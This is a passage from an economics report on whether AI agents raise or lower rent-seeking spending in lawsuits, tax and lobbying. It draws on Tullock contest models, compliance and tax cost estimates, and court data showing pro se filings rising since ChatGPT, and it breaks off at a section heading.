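Total spending rises most clearly when cheaper effort makes small claims worth pursuing. In a lawsuit between evenly matched sides, the plaintiff expects to net a quarter of the claim's value after paying for its effort, so suing is worthwhile only if the claim is at least four times the fixed cost of starting. If a lawyer charges $3,000 to open a case, claims under $12,000 aren't worth filing. If an agent does it for $50, the threshold falls to $200. A $2,000 dispute that used to produce no legal spending now leads each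 side to spend $500 on effort and the plaintiff another $50 to start, which together is more than half the amount in dispute. Across all claims between $200 and $12,000, this probably adds more to total spending than any change within existing cases. Some of the new spending helps people recover money that is theirs, but the contest model doesn't separate it from the rest.

### How much the extra effort counts

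In the two-firm contest, total spending is r times $500,000, so the firms that spent $300,000 each at the start of this report were behaving as if r were 1.2. At an r of 2, they would together spend $1 million, the full value of the prize. When r is higher than that, no fixed amount makes sense for both of two identical firms, and each has to make its spending unpredictable. In the extreme case, where the side with more effort always wins, each firm picks an amount at random between nothing and $1 million, and their combined spending averages $1 million.

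It is hard to say whether AI will raise or lower r. An official with an AI assistant may notice a good argument on page 400 that a tired reader would have missed, so writing that page could improve the applicant's chances. But if ten applications are equally long and polished, their length and polish may no longer help an official choose between them. An overwhelmed official may skim or decide by rule of thumb.

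The kind of effort also matters. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) separates routine work, which AI makes much more productive, from creative work. In a lawsuit, finding and summarising precedents is routine, while inventing a new strategy or judging the opponent's psychology is creative. In a small extension of the Tullock contest where routine effort has an exponent of 0.6 and creative effort has an exponent of 0.4, the two firms together spend $300,000 on routine work and $200,000 on creative work. A lower price for routine work changes neither figure. But if the adjudicator learns to discount routine work, so that its exponent falls to 0.2, spending on it falls to $100,000 and total spending falls to $300,000. AI can therefore reduce total spending by making some kinds of effort so common that adjudicators give them less weight.

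The adjudicator's behaviour may also change. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models the peer review of scientific papers, where AI reduces the effort authors need to polish a manuscript and the effort reviewers need to produce something that looks like a review. The intensity of the contest between authors depends on how hard the reviewers work, whereas ordinary contest models hold it fixed. If overworked judges or officials read submissions less carefully, r falls, and so does the waste. At an r of 0.5 the two firms would spend only $250,000. But the decision would also depend less on evidence, so a low r is not always a good sign.

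Total spending also depends on whether each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. So far every page has cost the same, but a scarce expert's time gets more expensive as one buys more of it. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) shows that a contest with an r below 1 is mathematically the same as one in which each further unit of output costs more than the last. If the cost of effort x rises as x to the power γ, n contestants spend (1/γ)(n − 1)/n of the prize. For two firms, a $1 million prize and a γ of 2, that is $250,000. A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent for a thousand times the price of one, so agents may push γ down towards 1, where total spending is $500,000. Agents could therefore raise total spending substantially by ending the scarcity of experts, even though a lower price per page has no effect on it in the basic result.

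The formula for γ comes from Frankel and Kartik (2026). *How Wasteful is Signaling?* contrasts the competition that formula describes with one in which people make an effort to show how good they are. For example, a research group might write a careful grant proposal because a weak group would find that harder. In the paper's main case, applicants spend a share β/(β + σ) of the gain from being recognised as good on proving it, where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how much easier the proof is for better applicants. Making proposals easier for everyone doesn't change this share, and neither does changing γ, because applicants adjust how much they write until they spend as much on standing out as before.

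AI could still raise that share if it helps weak applicants more than strong ones, because σ would fall. With β and σ both at 1, applicants' effort uses up half of what they stand to gain. If σ drops to 0.25, it uses up 80%. The formula assumes that effort still sorts good applicants from bad ones. If agents made all proposals equally good, there would be no point in reading them. Frankel and Kartik also stress that sorting has a value of its own, so a wasteful signal may be better than none.

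### Who ends up with the money

The $500,000 that the firms spend is a waste only to the extent that it uses up people's time or other resources. If an AI company charges $10 for a page that costs it $1 to produce, only $50,000 of the firms' spending pays for computing. The other $450,000 is profit for the AI company, which is a transfer. Including the ministry's reading, the contest now uses up $300,000 of resources. When lawyers wrote the pages for $100 each, it used up $525,000, assuming the lawyers could have earned as much doing something useful. By this measure, AI has cut the waste by more than two-fifths, even though the firms still spend the same amount.

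Competition between AI companies makes matters worse here, though it would normally improve them. If it drives the price down to $1 a page, the firms order 500,000 pages, all of the $500,000 they spend goes on computing, and reading everything would cost the ministry $2.5 million. A supplier with market power would charge more, so the firms would order fewer pages. This is a weak argument for monopoly, since the same company would presumably also overcharge for useful work. Companies will also spend resources competing for such a large profit, as Tullock and Posner argued about other monopolies.

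### The comparison with coal

Lawyers have started to discuss this question, which they call the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased England's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, applies this to the law and predicts that AI will increase the total amount of legal work.

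Energy economists measure the effect as a rebound, the share of the expected saving that extra use offsets. Total consumption rises only if the rebound exceeds 100%, which is called "backfire". According to a 2016 review that Chang cites, the rebound from consumers' direct and indirect responses is typically 20 to 40%, and price effects add another 20 to 30% in oil markets. A British report from 2007 concluded that backfire may be rare.

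In the licence contest, the firms spend as much in total when a page costs $10 as when it costs $100, because they write enough extra pages to use up the $450,000 they would otherwise save. This rebound of exactly 100% is far above the usual figure for energy, because people who can heat their homes more cheaply soon get warm enough, while a litigant never gets far enough ahead to stop if the other side can catch up. Road traffic is a closer comparison than coal. Chang cites research finding that traffic on urban interstates grows nearly one for one with new capacity. Drivers slow each other down, so the time a new lane saves disappears as others start using it.

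The two arguments also differ in the value of the extra consumption. More coal meant more train journeys and cloth, but when two opponents each file ten briefs instead of one, the additional briefs may largely cancel out.

Chang's case rests mostly on entry, where it is fairly strong. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. That figure measures need, and many of these people might not take legal action at any price. Requests for help are a better sign of demand. The organisations it funds receive nearly two million a year and turn away 49%. Chang accepts that a poor family may be unable to afford a lawyer even if the rate falls from $250 an hour to $25, and expects the growth to come through legal aid. If AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant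 by 80%, a clinic can represent five tenants for what one used to cost. The clinic's budget is fixed, so its own spending doesn't rise, but four more landlords now face an opponent with a lawyer and will have to spend more.

Chang also expects standards to rise. After computerised legal research arrived in 1973, lawyers did more research and clients came to expect it, and word processors made documents longer. The contest model predicts this too. However, lawyers may not do the additional work, since total spending can hold steady while money moves from law firms to AI companies. Chang cites the record 93.4% of 2024 law graduates who found work within ten months as evidence that AI is not threatening lawyers' jobs, but only 30% of lawyers in a survey from that year were using AI, so it was too early to tell.

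### People spend more than the model predicts

Everything so far assumes that contestants calculate correctly and care only about money. Economists have tested this by giving volunteers money to spend on a contest for a cash prize. In the first such experiment, in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. The model predicts that each will spend $2, but they spent significantly more.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews 30 experiments of this kind in which r was 1. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the model predicts, and the median excess was 72%. If the two firms in the licence example behaved like that, they would spend $860,000 instead of the predicted $500,000.

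The excess over predicted spending grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Because predicted spending also rises with the number of players, groups of two spent about 65% of the prize's value in total, groups of four about 121%, and groups of nine nearly three times its value. These results make the effect of cheaper entry look worse than it does in theory, where total spending never exceeds the prize's value.

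Sheremeta finds support for two main explanations for overspending in contests. The first is that people make mistakes, which raise spending when people have a lot to spend. When four players competed for a prize of 120 tokens, the model predicted that each would spend 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average if they had 60 tokens each and 21.0 if they had 40. The second is that people like winning. In another experiment, more than 40% of participants spent money on a contest whose prize was zero, and they also tended to spend more than the others when the prize was real.

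Overconfidence may add to this. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models people who overestimate what their effort achieves. Their overconfidence lowers spending when there are two contestants, but with more than two it can push the total above the value of the prize. It also leads more people to enter. Someone whose chatbot has praised a weak claim might well be overconfident in this way.

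None of this shows what agents would do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for studies comparing language models with people in Tullock contests and found none. In some other games, such as one where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models play closer to the theoretical solution than people do. Teo suggests that the models reproduce textbook solutions from their training data. If agents also played the theoretical solution in contests, and their principals let them, the median overspending would disappear and total spending would fall by about 42%.

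Models have also been more cooperative than people in some experiments. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. People cooperated 37% of the time. If agents competing for a rent quietly agreed to file short applications, everyone would save money. But the models in these experiments mostly had no client. An owner who wants to win can tell the agent to spend whatever it takes, so the human desire to win would still affect the contest.

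### Lawsuits, tax and lobbying

The basic contest model fits a lawsuit between two large companies fairly well. The amount in dispute is roughly fixed, each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other's, and both can buy the same tools. The model fits less well when one side is clearly right or when the parties settle before spending much.

Lawsuits also come in stages, which raises spending. If the two firms had to win two rounds out of three to get the licence, they would spend about $641,000 on average, up from $500,000 for a single round. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two sides never spend the full value of the prize if the contest can end after a limited number of rounds, although the upper limit on their spending rises with the minimum number of rounds needed to win. A side that falls behind tends to give up, which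 keeps the total down. If AI agents make it cheap to contest every motion, lawsuits may have more rounds as well as longer filings.

The entry version fits small claims better. The fixed cost of starting a claim has kept most people out, so spending should rise sharply as that cost falls. A defendant, unlike a firm deciding whether to apply for a licence, loses by staying out.

Tax planning is barely a contest, because one taxpayer's deduction doesn't reduce another's chance of getting the same deduction. Someone with simple affairs runs out of things to claim, so cheaper advice just saves them money. The danger is again that lower prices draw in more people. Suppose an adviser charges $20,000 for a scheme, and only the 100 people who would save more than that use it. If an agent offers it for $500, perhaps 10,000 people use it, and total fees rise from $2 million to $5 million. The total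 prize also grows, because the government loses revenue with every new user and has to find the money elsewhere.

Lobbying has many contestants, and they can often see what the others are doing. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, shows that when contestants move one after another and each can see the effort made so far, the early ones spend more to discourage the later ones, and total spending rises. Five contestants who move in turn spend more altogether than 24 who move at the same time without seeing each other's effort. The order makes no difference with two identical contestants, so lawsuits are less affected. Hinnosaar concludes that hiding effort would minimise rent-seeking. Laws that make lobbyists disclose their spending make effort more visible, although voters have other reasons to want these laws. AI agents that watch every public filing and respond within the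 hour would make lobbying more like a sequential contest and would probably raise total spending.

Two other features of lobbying work against a rise in total spending. A favourable rule usually helps a whole industry, so each company would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying. And where personal access decides the outcome, making letters cheaper to produce changes little.

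## How much is spent today on compliance, tax advice and litigation

Nobody publishes a figure for rent-seeking, only for the broader activities that include it. In the United States, regulatory compliance, tax filing and litigation each cost roughly $100 billion a year or more, while registered federal lobbying costs about $4 billion. An unknown share of this money is wasted, and most of the figures are too old or too rough to show whether AI has changed spending.

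### What firms pay their staff to follow rules

The most detailed estimate for regulation is based on job descriptions. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used the O\*NET database, which lists about 22 tasks for each occupation. They searched its 19,636 task statements for words such as "regulation", "statutes" and "ordinances", then checked the matches and removed false ones, such as "codes" that meant computer code. That left 829 tasks. They gave each task a score of up to 1, with lower scores for tasks only partly about regulation.

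An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by how much each task matters to the job. Compliance officers score highest, at 34.3%, so a firm that pays one $80,000 counts as spending $27,440 on compliance. Adding up these amounts across a firm's staff and dividing by its payroll gives the share of its wage bill spent on compliance.

The wage data come from a federal survey that covered about 1.2 million workplaces in each three-year cycle between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under a narrow definition, and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax work. For the whole economy in 2014, the narrow definition gives $79 billion. The broad one gives $239 billion, more than three times as much, partly because it also covers firms that sell legal and accounting services. Including equipment raises the broad estimate to $289 billion.

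The measure seems to follow real changes in the rules. After a 2005 law exempted oil and gas facilities from some environmental regulation, the industry's compliance share fell. It rose when new rules followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Another measure, which counts restrictive words in the federal rulebook, instead went up after the 2005 exemption.

Firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share on compliance. In the published version of Trebbi and Zhang's study, their share is about 47% greater than the smallest firms' and 18% greater than the largest firms'. Many rules exempt small firms, and large firms can hand the work to specialists. An agent that did a specialist's work cheaply might therefore help mid-sized firms most. But exemptions also give firms a reason to stay small enough to qualify, and cheap advice would help them do so.

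These estimates leave out buildings, investments that firms abandon because of regulation, and fees to outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Total compliance costs grew by about 1% a year after inflation from 2002 to 2014, around half as fast as the economy.

### Filing taxes

Tax agencies measure the time and money spent on compliance more directly, by surveying taxpayers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that Americans will spend 1.948 billion hours on individual income tax returns in fiscal year 2026, or 11 hours and 27 minutes per return, and pay $49.8 billion for software, preparers and postage. The Treasury values the time at $42.0 billion, for a total of $91.8 billion.

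Businesses file far fewer returns but spend more on them. In its *Supporting Statement* on business returns, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) puts their total for the same year at 857 million hours and $131.8 billion. A taxable corporation with income above $100 million spends $678,700 on average, while one with income below $100,000 spends $1,900. The smaller corporations spend a larger share of their income, at least 1.9% compared with less than 0.7%.

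*The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (Brady, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of 6.93 billion hours and $477 billion for all federal taxes. Brady works for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, and built the total from the IRS's estimates for each form. Nearly a third of the hours come from one form, on which brokers report their customers' sales. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms, so the estimate implies half an hour for each one, which is hard to believe because brokers presumably produce them by computer.

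Brady also values every hour at $46.15, the average hourly compensation of workers outside the federal government. The official estimates work out to about $22 an hour for individuals and $61 for businesses. For individual returns, Brady's higher rate alone raises the cost from $91.8 billion to $139.7 billion.

Changes in method can affect these estimates even more than the price put on an hour. In 2019 the IRS estimated that business returns took 3.344 billion hours, almost four times the current figure. According to Brady, the IRS had been overestimating businesses' hours and corrected this in 2020. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing this might attribute the drop to new software.

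Britain's figures are less complete. The National Audit Office's *The administrative cost of the tax system* (2025) reports that complying with the tax system costs businesses £15.4 billion a year, of which £6.6 billion goes to accountants, software developers and other intermediaries. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, produced the estimate, but in most cases it has not researched how long the work takes since 2015. It has no such estimate for individuals. For other regulation, the UK government's *Technical annex* on its plan to cut paperwork puts the administrative burden on businesses at £22.4 billion a year.

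### Lawsuits and lobbying

No official body adds up what Americans spend on lawsuits. The most quoted total comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which estimated tort costs at $529 billion for 2022 in *Costs Paid in the U.S. Tort System Reach a Record High* (2024). Tort cases are those in which people sue over injuries and similar wrongs, and the total includes the compensation that plaintiffs receive. In an earlier edition, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) reported that 53% of the $443 billion total for 2020 went to plaintiffs, which leaves about $208 billion for litigation costs and other expenses. If the split was the same in 2022, that year's figure would be about $249 billion.

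Law firms' revenue is a more neutral measure. It covers much more than lawsuits, including wills, house purchases and contracts, but leaves out companies' own legal departments. The quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411*, the official series for legal services, add up to $447 billion for 2025. About $295 billion of this came from business clients, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*.

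Spending on lobbying is much smaller than these sums, although the decisions it aims to influence can be worth far more. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles lobbyists' disclosures, counted about $4.4 billion of spending on federal lobbying in 2024. Its total excludes advertising campaigns, lobbying of state governments and the work of advisers who don't have to register as lobbyists.

| Activity | Year | Amount | Source |
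|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance by US firms' staff | 2014 | $79 billion to $239 billion | Trebbi and colleagues |
| US individual income tax returns | Fiscal 2026 | $91.8 billion | U.S. Department of the Treasury |
| US business income tax returns | Fiscal 2026 | $131.8 billion | IRS |
| UK businesses' tax compliance | Published 2025 | £15.4 billion | National Audit Office |
| UK businesses' other regulatory paperwork | 2024 prices | £22.4 billion | UK government |
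| US tort costs, including compensation | 2022 | $529 billion | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| US legal services revenue | 2025 | $447 billion | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Registered US federal lobbying | 2024 | About $4.4 billion | OpenSecrets |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, when a company pays a law firm for help with its tax return, the fee is part of both the firm's revenue and the company's filing cost.

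### Why the totals don't measure waste

Much of this spending is useful. When American regulators tightened the rules for manufacturing medicines in 2008, including those on quality control and staff training, drug companies' compliance share rose sharply, but patients may well be safer as a result. Trebbi and colleagues measure only the costs of compliance, not the benefits of regulation. Tax compliance also helps governments collect revenue. HMRC collected £829 billion in 2023–24, and the £15.4 billion that businesses spent on compliance is less than 2% of that.

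Estimates of savings need the same caution. The British government estimates that lighter reporting requirements save companies, mostly smaller ones, £192 million a year. That figure excludes indirect effects, such as any losses to lenders and investors who have less information about these companies.

Spending on lawsuits is harder to judge. More than half of the Chamber's total for 2020 reached plaintiffs, and the system is meant to compensate those with genuine injuries. The rest includes both the unavoidable cost of finding out who was right and money spent on wearing down the other side, but the totals don't separate the two.

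Tax planning is especially hard to isolate in the figures. The Treasury and the IRS both include it in the burden of filing, alongside record-keeping and completing forms. An hour an accountant spends looking for a missing receipt therefore adds as much to the total as an hour spent moving profit to a lower-taxed subsidiary. When a company's own staff do the planning, the cost is hidden in the wage bill. The keyword method of Trebbi and colleagues has the same weakness, because a task description can mention regulations whether the worker follows them or looks for ways around them.

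The totals also miss some of the waste. The official American definition excludes losses from poor choices that people make because of deductions and credits, such as the apartment blocks in Krueger's example, which investors overbuilt for tax reasons. It also excludes the government's own costs. In Britain, HMRC spent £4.3 billion collecting tax in 2023–24, including £2.4 billion on compliance work, part of which is catching people who underpay. Tullock would have counted some of that £2.4 billion as a cost of rent-seeking, like the locks people buy to keep out thieves.

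### Splitting one compliance budget

A firm's compliance spending can cover three kinds of work. Some is required by law, such as testing products or filing accounts. Some lowers the firm's obligations, for example by relabelling employees as contractors. The rest only matches what rivals do. A bidder for public contracts might pay for certificates that no rule requires, because the other bidders have them.

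| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Required work | $8 million | $5 million |
| Lowering its obligations | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Matching rivals | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Waste, if only required work is useful | $2 million | $5 million |
| Waste, if half the work on lowering obligations is also useful | $1.25 million | $3.5 million |

The last row accounts for reliefs that lawmakers want firms to claim, such as a tax credit for research. Some required work may be wasteful too, because established companies sometimes lobby for rules that burden their competitors. If a fifth of firm B's required work came from such a rule, its waste would rise from $5 million to $6 million.

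These splits are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The estimates of waste in the table range from 12.5% to 50% of the budget. That would be $30 billion to $120 billion of the $239 billion that Trebbi and colleagues found with their broad definition. The lower share of the narrow total of $79 billion would be only $10 billion. A better estimate would need records of why people did the work, which companies have little reason to keep or share.

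The split also determines how AI agents would change the total. Suppose agents cut the price of all this work by nine-tenths. The law limits how much work is required, so firm B's spending on required work falls from $5 million to $0.5 million. If the firm was already using every way to lower its obligations, its spending on lowering them falls from $3 million to $0.3 million. But matching rivals is a contest, and in the basic contest model a lower price leaves spending unchanged, at $2 million.

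Firm B's total bill then drops to $2.8 million, and the share spent on matching rivals rises from 20% to 71%. The firm and society are both better off, unless someone has to read ten times as many certificates. But if the firm also finds ten times as many ways to lower its obligations, it will keep spending $3 million on them, and the public will lose more revenue or protection than before. Total spending could therefore fall while the public's losses grow.

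### Where talented people go

Spending totals are also a poor guide to what the people doing this work could have done instead. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that the most able people go where ability earns the most. They argue that the economy grows when these people start and run companies, because they develop new products and methods, but that in rent-seeking they mostly redistribute what others produce. Comparing countries, they found that growth was faster where a larger share of college students studied engineering and slower where a larger share studied law.

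This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that lawyers slow growth. A country with expanding industry needs more engineers and trains them, which would produce the same pattern. In many countries people also often study law to enter the civil service or business, so the number of law students is a poor guide to the number of people working on lawsuits. The comparison also treats lawyers who write the enforceable contracts that companies depend on the same as lawyers who overwhelm opponents with paperwork.

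The argument suggests a benefit that spending totals would miss. If contestants spend as much as before but pay more to AI companies and less to lawyers, some able people could move to other work. That would help only if their new work was more productive, and the data centres that replaced them would have their own costs.

### Spending since AI arrived

No one can yet tell from the tax figures whether AI has saved anyone time. The IRS bases its estimates for businesses on a survey about 2019 tax returns, carried out in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It adjusts the results every year for new laws and changes in the mix of taxpayers. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the estimated time spent on business returns fell by 78 million hours while out-of-pocket costs rose by $7.6 billion. This isn't good evidence that businesses were paying for software that saved them time, because the IRS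 reports that refinements to its model moved almost $5 billion from one category to the other.

Time spent on individual returns also fell, by 181 million hours. Technical adjustments subtracted 213 million hours, and new laws added 32 million. Compliance work outside tax is also hard to track over time, because Trebbi and colleagues' data stop in 2014.

The Census Bureau has more recent figures for law firms' revenue, which grew by 3.1% in 2023, 8.4% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025. Growth in 2025 was the fastest for any full year since the series began in late 2003. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was 13.9% higher than a year earlier. If AI is making legal work cheaper, that had not reduced clients' total payments to law firms by March 2026.

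These figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Revenue grew by 9.2% in 2021, before these tools were in use, so other causes can produce growth of this size. The figures also aren't adjusted for price changes. If lawyers raised their fees by 7% in 2025, for example, they sold only about 3% more work. A busy year for mergers would also raise revenue, without any change in how people fight lawsuits.

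Revenue from clients other than businesses, a group that includes households, can be calculated by subtracting business revenue from the total. It was 3.7% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. This year-over-year growth rose every quarter, reaching 16.1% at the end of 2025 and 27.6% in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue from businesses grew by only 6.6%. The pattern would fit with cheaper help drawing more individuals into legal disputes, some of whom then hire lawyers. But lawyers in injury cases often take a share of the compensation, so a few very large settlements could also explain part of the growth.

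Law firms' revenue leaves out the people AI may have affected most. Someone who uses a chatbot to sue without a lawyer pays no law firm, although the opponent may have to. A company that replaces its outside lawyers with an AI subscription lowers law firms' revenue but may not lower its own spending by as much. The figures also end six months before Muse and Dots were launched. So far they are more consistent with the prediction that spending will hold up or rise than with the prediction that it will fall, but they would look much the same if AI had made no difference.

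## Lawsuits filed with AI: volume, burden and results

Courts record every case, so they are a good place to test whether more people enter a contest when competing takes less effort. In the United States, people without lawyers have filed far more federal lawsuits since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI probably explains much of the increase. The added cases seem to turn out about as badly for plaintiffs as earlier ones did. Judges dismiss most of them and plaintiffs almost never win a judgment, though a sizeable minority settle.

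The largest study, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* by doctoral students Shah and Levy (2026), used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, along with 46 million docket entries. (A docket is the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings in a case.) The study left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as thousands of linked claims about one product.

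Pro se litigants, people who represent themselves in court, accounted for about 11% of these cases for almost two decades. By fiscal 2025 their share had risen to 16.8%, and they were filing nearly twice as many cases a year as before.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
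| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The number of cases with lawyers did not fall over the period, so most of the new pro se litigants are probably people who would not otherwise have sued. Shah and Levy can't rule out that lawyers lost some clients to self-representation and replaced them with new ones.

It is unclear whether the rise has continued at the same speed. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 pro se suits "so far in 2026" as of May. If the count starts in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, the pace is about 44,000 a year, only slightly above 2025. If it starts in January, the pace is about 70,000 a year.

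### Where the new cases are

Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories of lawsuit by how often people represented themselves (pro se) before AI. The pro se share rose steeply in the half where this was common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination. It barely changed in the other half, which includes patents, product liability and insurance. About 63% of the cases in the first group belong to categories for which the courts publish a standard complaint form, and none in the second group do. So the growth is mostly in cases where writing a clear account of what happened is a large part of the work.

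In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found much the same in about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was almost flat before ChatGPT and then grew by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. In civil rights cases it rose from 28.2% to 35.6%. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases, and it fell in Social Security and immigration cases. Social Security plaintiffs ask a judge to find a legal error in an agency's existing record, which is harder for a lay person than telling a story.

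In all but six states, pro se filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded their highest annual number before AI. The most unusual case is Vermont, where pro se suits went from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the new suits asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants had shared instructions online for filing there, and one popular guide on Reddit recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it.

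Each of these applicants had a real grievance. But if the immigration service has a fixed number of staff, an order to decide one application moves that person ahead of others who have waited just as long. If everyone sues, no one moves ahead, and every application now involves a lawsuit. The suits would help applicants as a group only if they pushed the service to work faster or hire more people. Leaving out Vermont lowers the national pro se share by at most half a percentage point.

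### More work per case

Judges and clerks also have more to do in each case. Pro se cases filed in spring 2025, the latest that Shah and Levy could follow for 180 days, generated 158% more docket entries per court in that time than pro se cases did before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have grown by about 87%. The increase in cases therefore added more work than the increase in entries per case. In categories where people often managed without a lawyer, entries per case rose by almost half, while in the others they hardly changed (19.0 to 19.2).

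Docket entries per case have also risen in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers, too, are using AI to write more. A docket lists both sides' filings and the judge's orders, so these totals don't show who started the increase.

So far the courts have kept up, with about the same share of pro se cases ending within 180 days as in 2015–2019. Judges and their staff may be working harder, or they may be spending less time on each filing, which would do hidden harm to everyone whose case deserves a careful reading.

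### How much of this is AI

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of these changes. Everybody got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. They point instead to a share that had been stable for many years and started to climb soon after the tools arrived, in the kinds of cases where the tools should help most.

They also checked the complaints themselves for AI-generated text by running a random sample of 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 36 of the 200 (18%) from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers. It probably underrepresents pro se litigants, because it comes from an archive that relies on uploads by users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers.

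Tools for detecting AI-written text can be very unreliable on legal documents. *Detection Objection*, a paper by a Stanford team, studied complaints from four state courts. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, summarised the paper in November 2026 in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. According to the summary, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal prose has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, so a detector has fewer clues for telling AI writing from human writing.

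The researchers calibrated their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings that had certainly involved AI, because judges had caught fake citations in them. They estimated what share of new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar level in San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection. Among Santa Clara complaints by people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). These numbers may be too low, since people caught with fake citations are presumably careless, and a careful user's complaint may not resemble theirs.

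The range from 10% to 98% weakens Shah and Levy's result less than one might expect. An overly sensitive detector would have flagged many complaints from before ChatGPT, and theirs flagged only one. However, it could easily have missed AI text. The Stanford team found that Pangram either failed on filings known to involve AI or needed extensive tuning. The true share in early 2026 is therefore more likely above 18% than below it.

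Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also questions the detector, partly because studies have found that such tools wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. That concern is fair in general, but such errors would also have appeared in complaints from before 2023. The paper also mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers.

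Its better argument is that other things changed at the same time. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people in financial trouble often end up in court without a lawyer. Georgetown Law counted a 42% rise in pro se filings in federal court between 2008 and 2012, before AI chatbots were available. In 2025 the federal government also enforced fewer laws on people's behalf, so people who could once have left a case to the government had to bring it themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost 70% of its lawyers.

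Debt is the weaker of these explanations. When people who fall behind on payments end up in court, they are usually defendants, so rising debt should have increased the number of defendants without lawyers, but that number fell. Hardship can also lead people to sue, as when a homeowner tries to stop a foreclosure, but it would be odd for it to double the number of plaintiffs without adding defendants.

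The retreat from enforcement fits better, since it could explain part of the jump in fiscal 2025, when pro se filings grew by about 10,000, and part of the growth in civil rights cases. It can't explain fiscal 2024, when the pro se share had already risen by three points, because that year ended before the new administration took office.

AI text in court filings doesn't prove that AI caused the rise in filings, because people now use AI to write almost everything. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* (August 2026), Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that nobody has yet shown whether AI brings cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out. A legal aid office could test this by offering a drafting tool to a random half of the people it has to turn away and counting how many in each half go on to sue. Even without such a test,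 AI is the best single explanation for a rise at this time, in these kinds of cases and in nearly every state, but it is probably not the only one.

Georgetown Law also objects to the word "burden", which it thinks blames poor people for using the only help they can afford. Shah and Levy use it to mean the work a court has to do whether the claim is good or bad. Judging by their numbers, though, pro se litigants are probably not the main source of the extra work. Cases with lawyers are about five times as common, so they add more in total even though the increase per case is smaller. If the averages for spring 2025 hold for a whole year, pro se cases add roughly 570,000 docket entries compared with the period before AI, and cases with lawyers add more than 800,000. An entry in a pro se case may take longer to deal with, because judges have to read these filings charitably and look past technical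 defects.

### What the plaintiffs got

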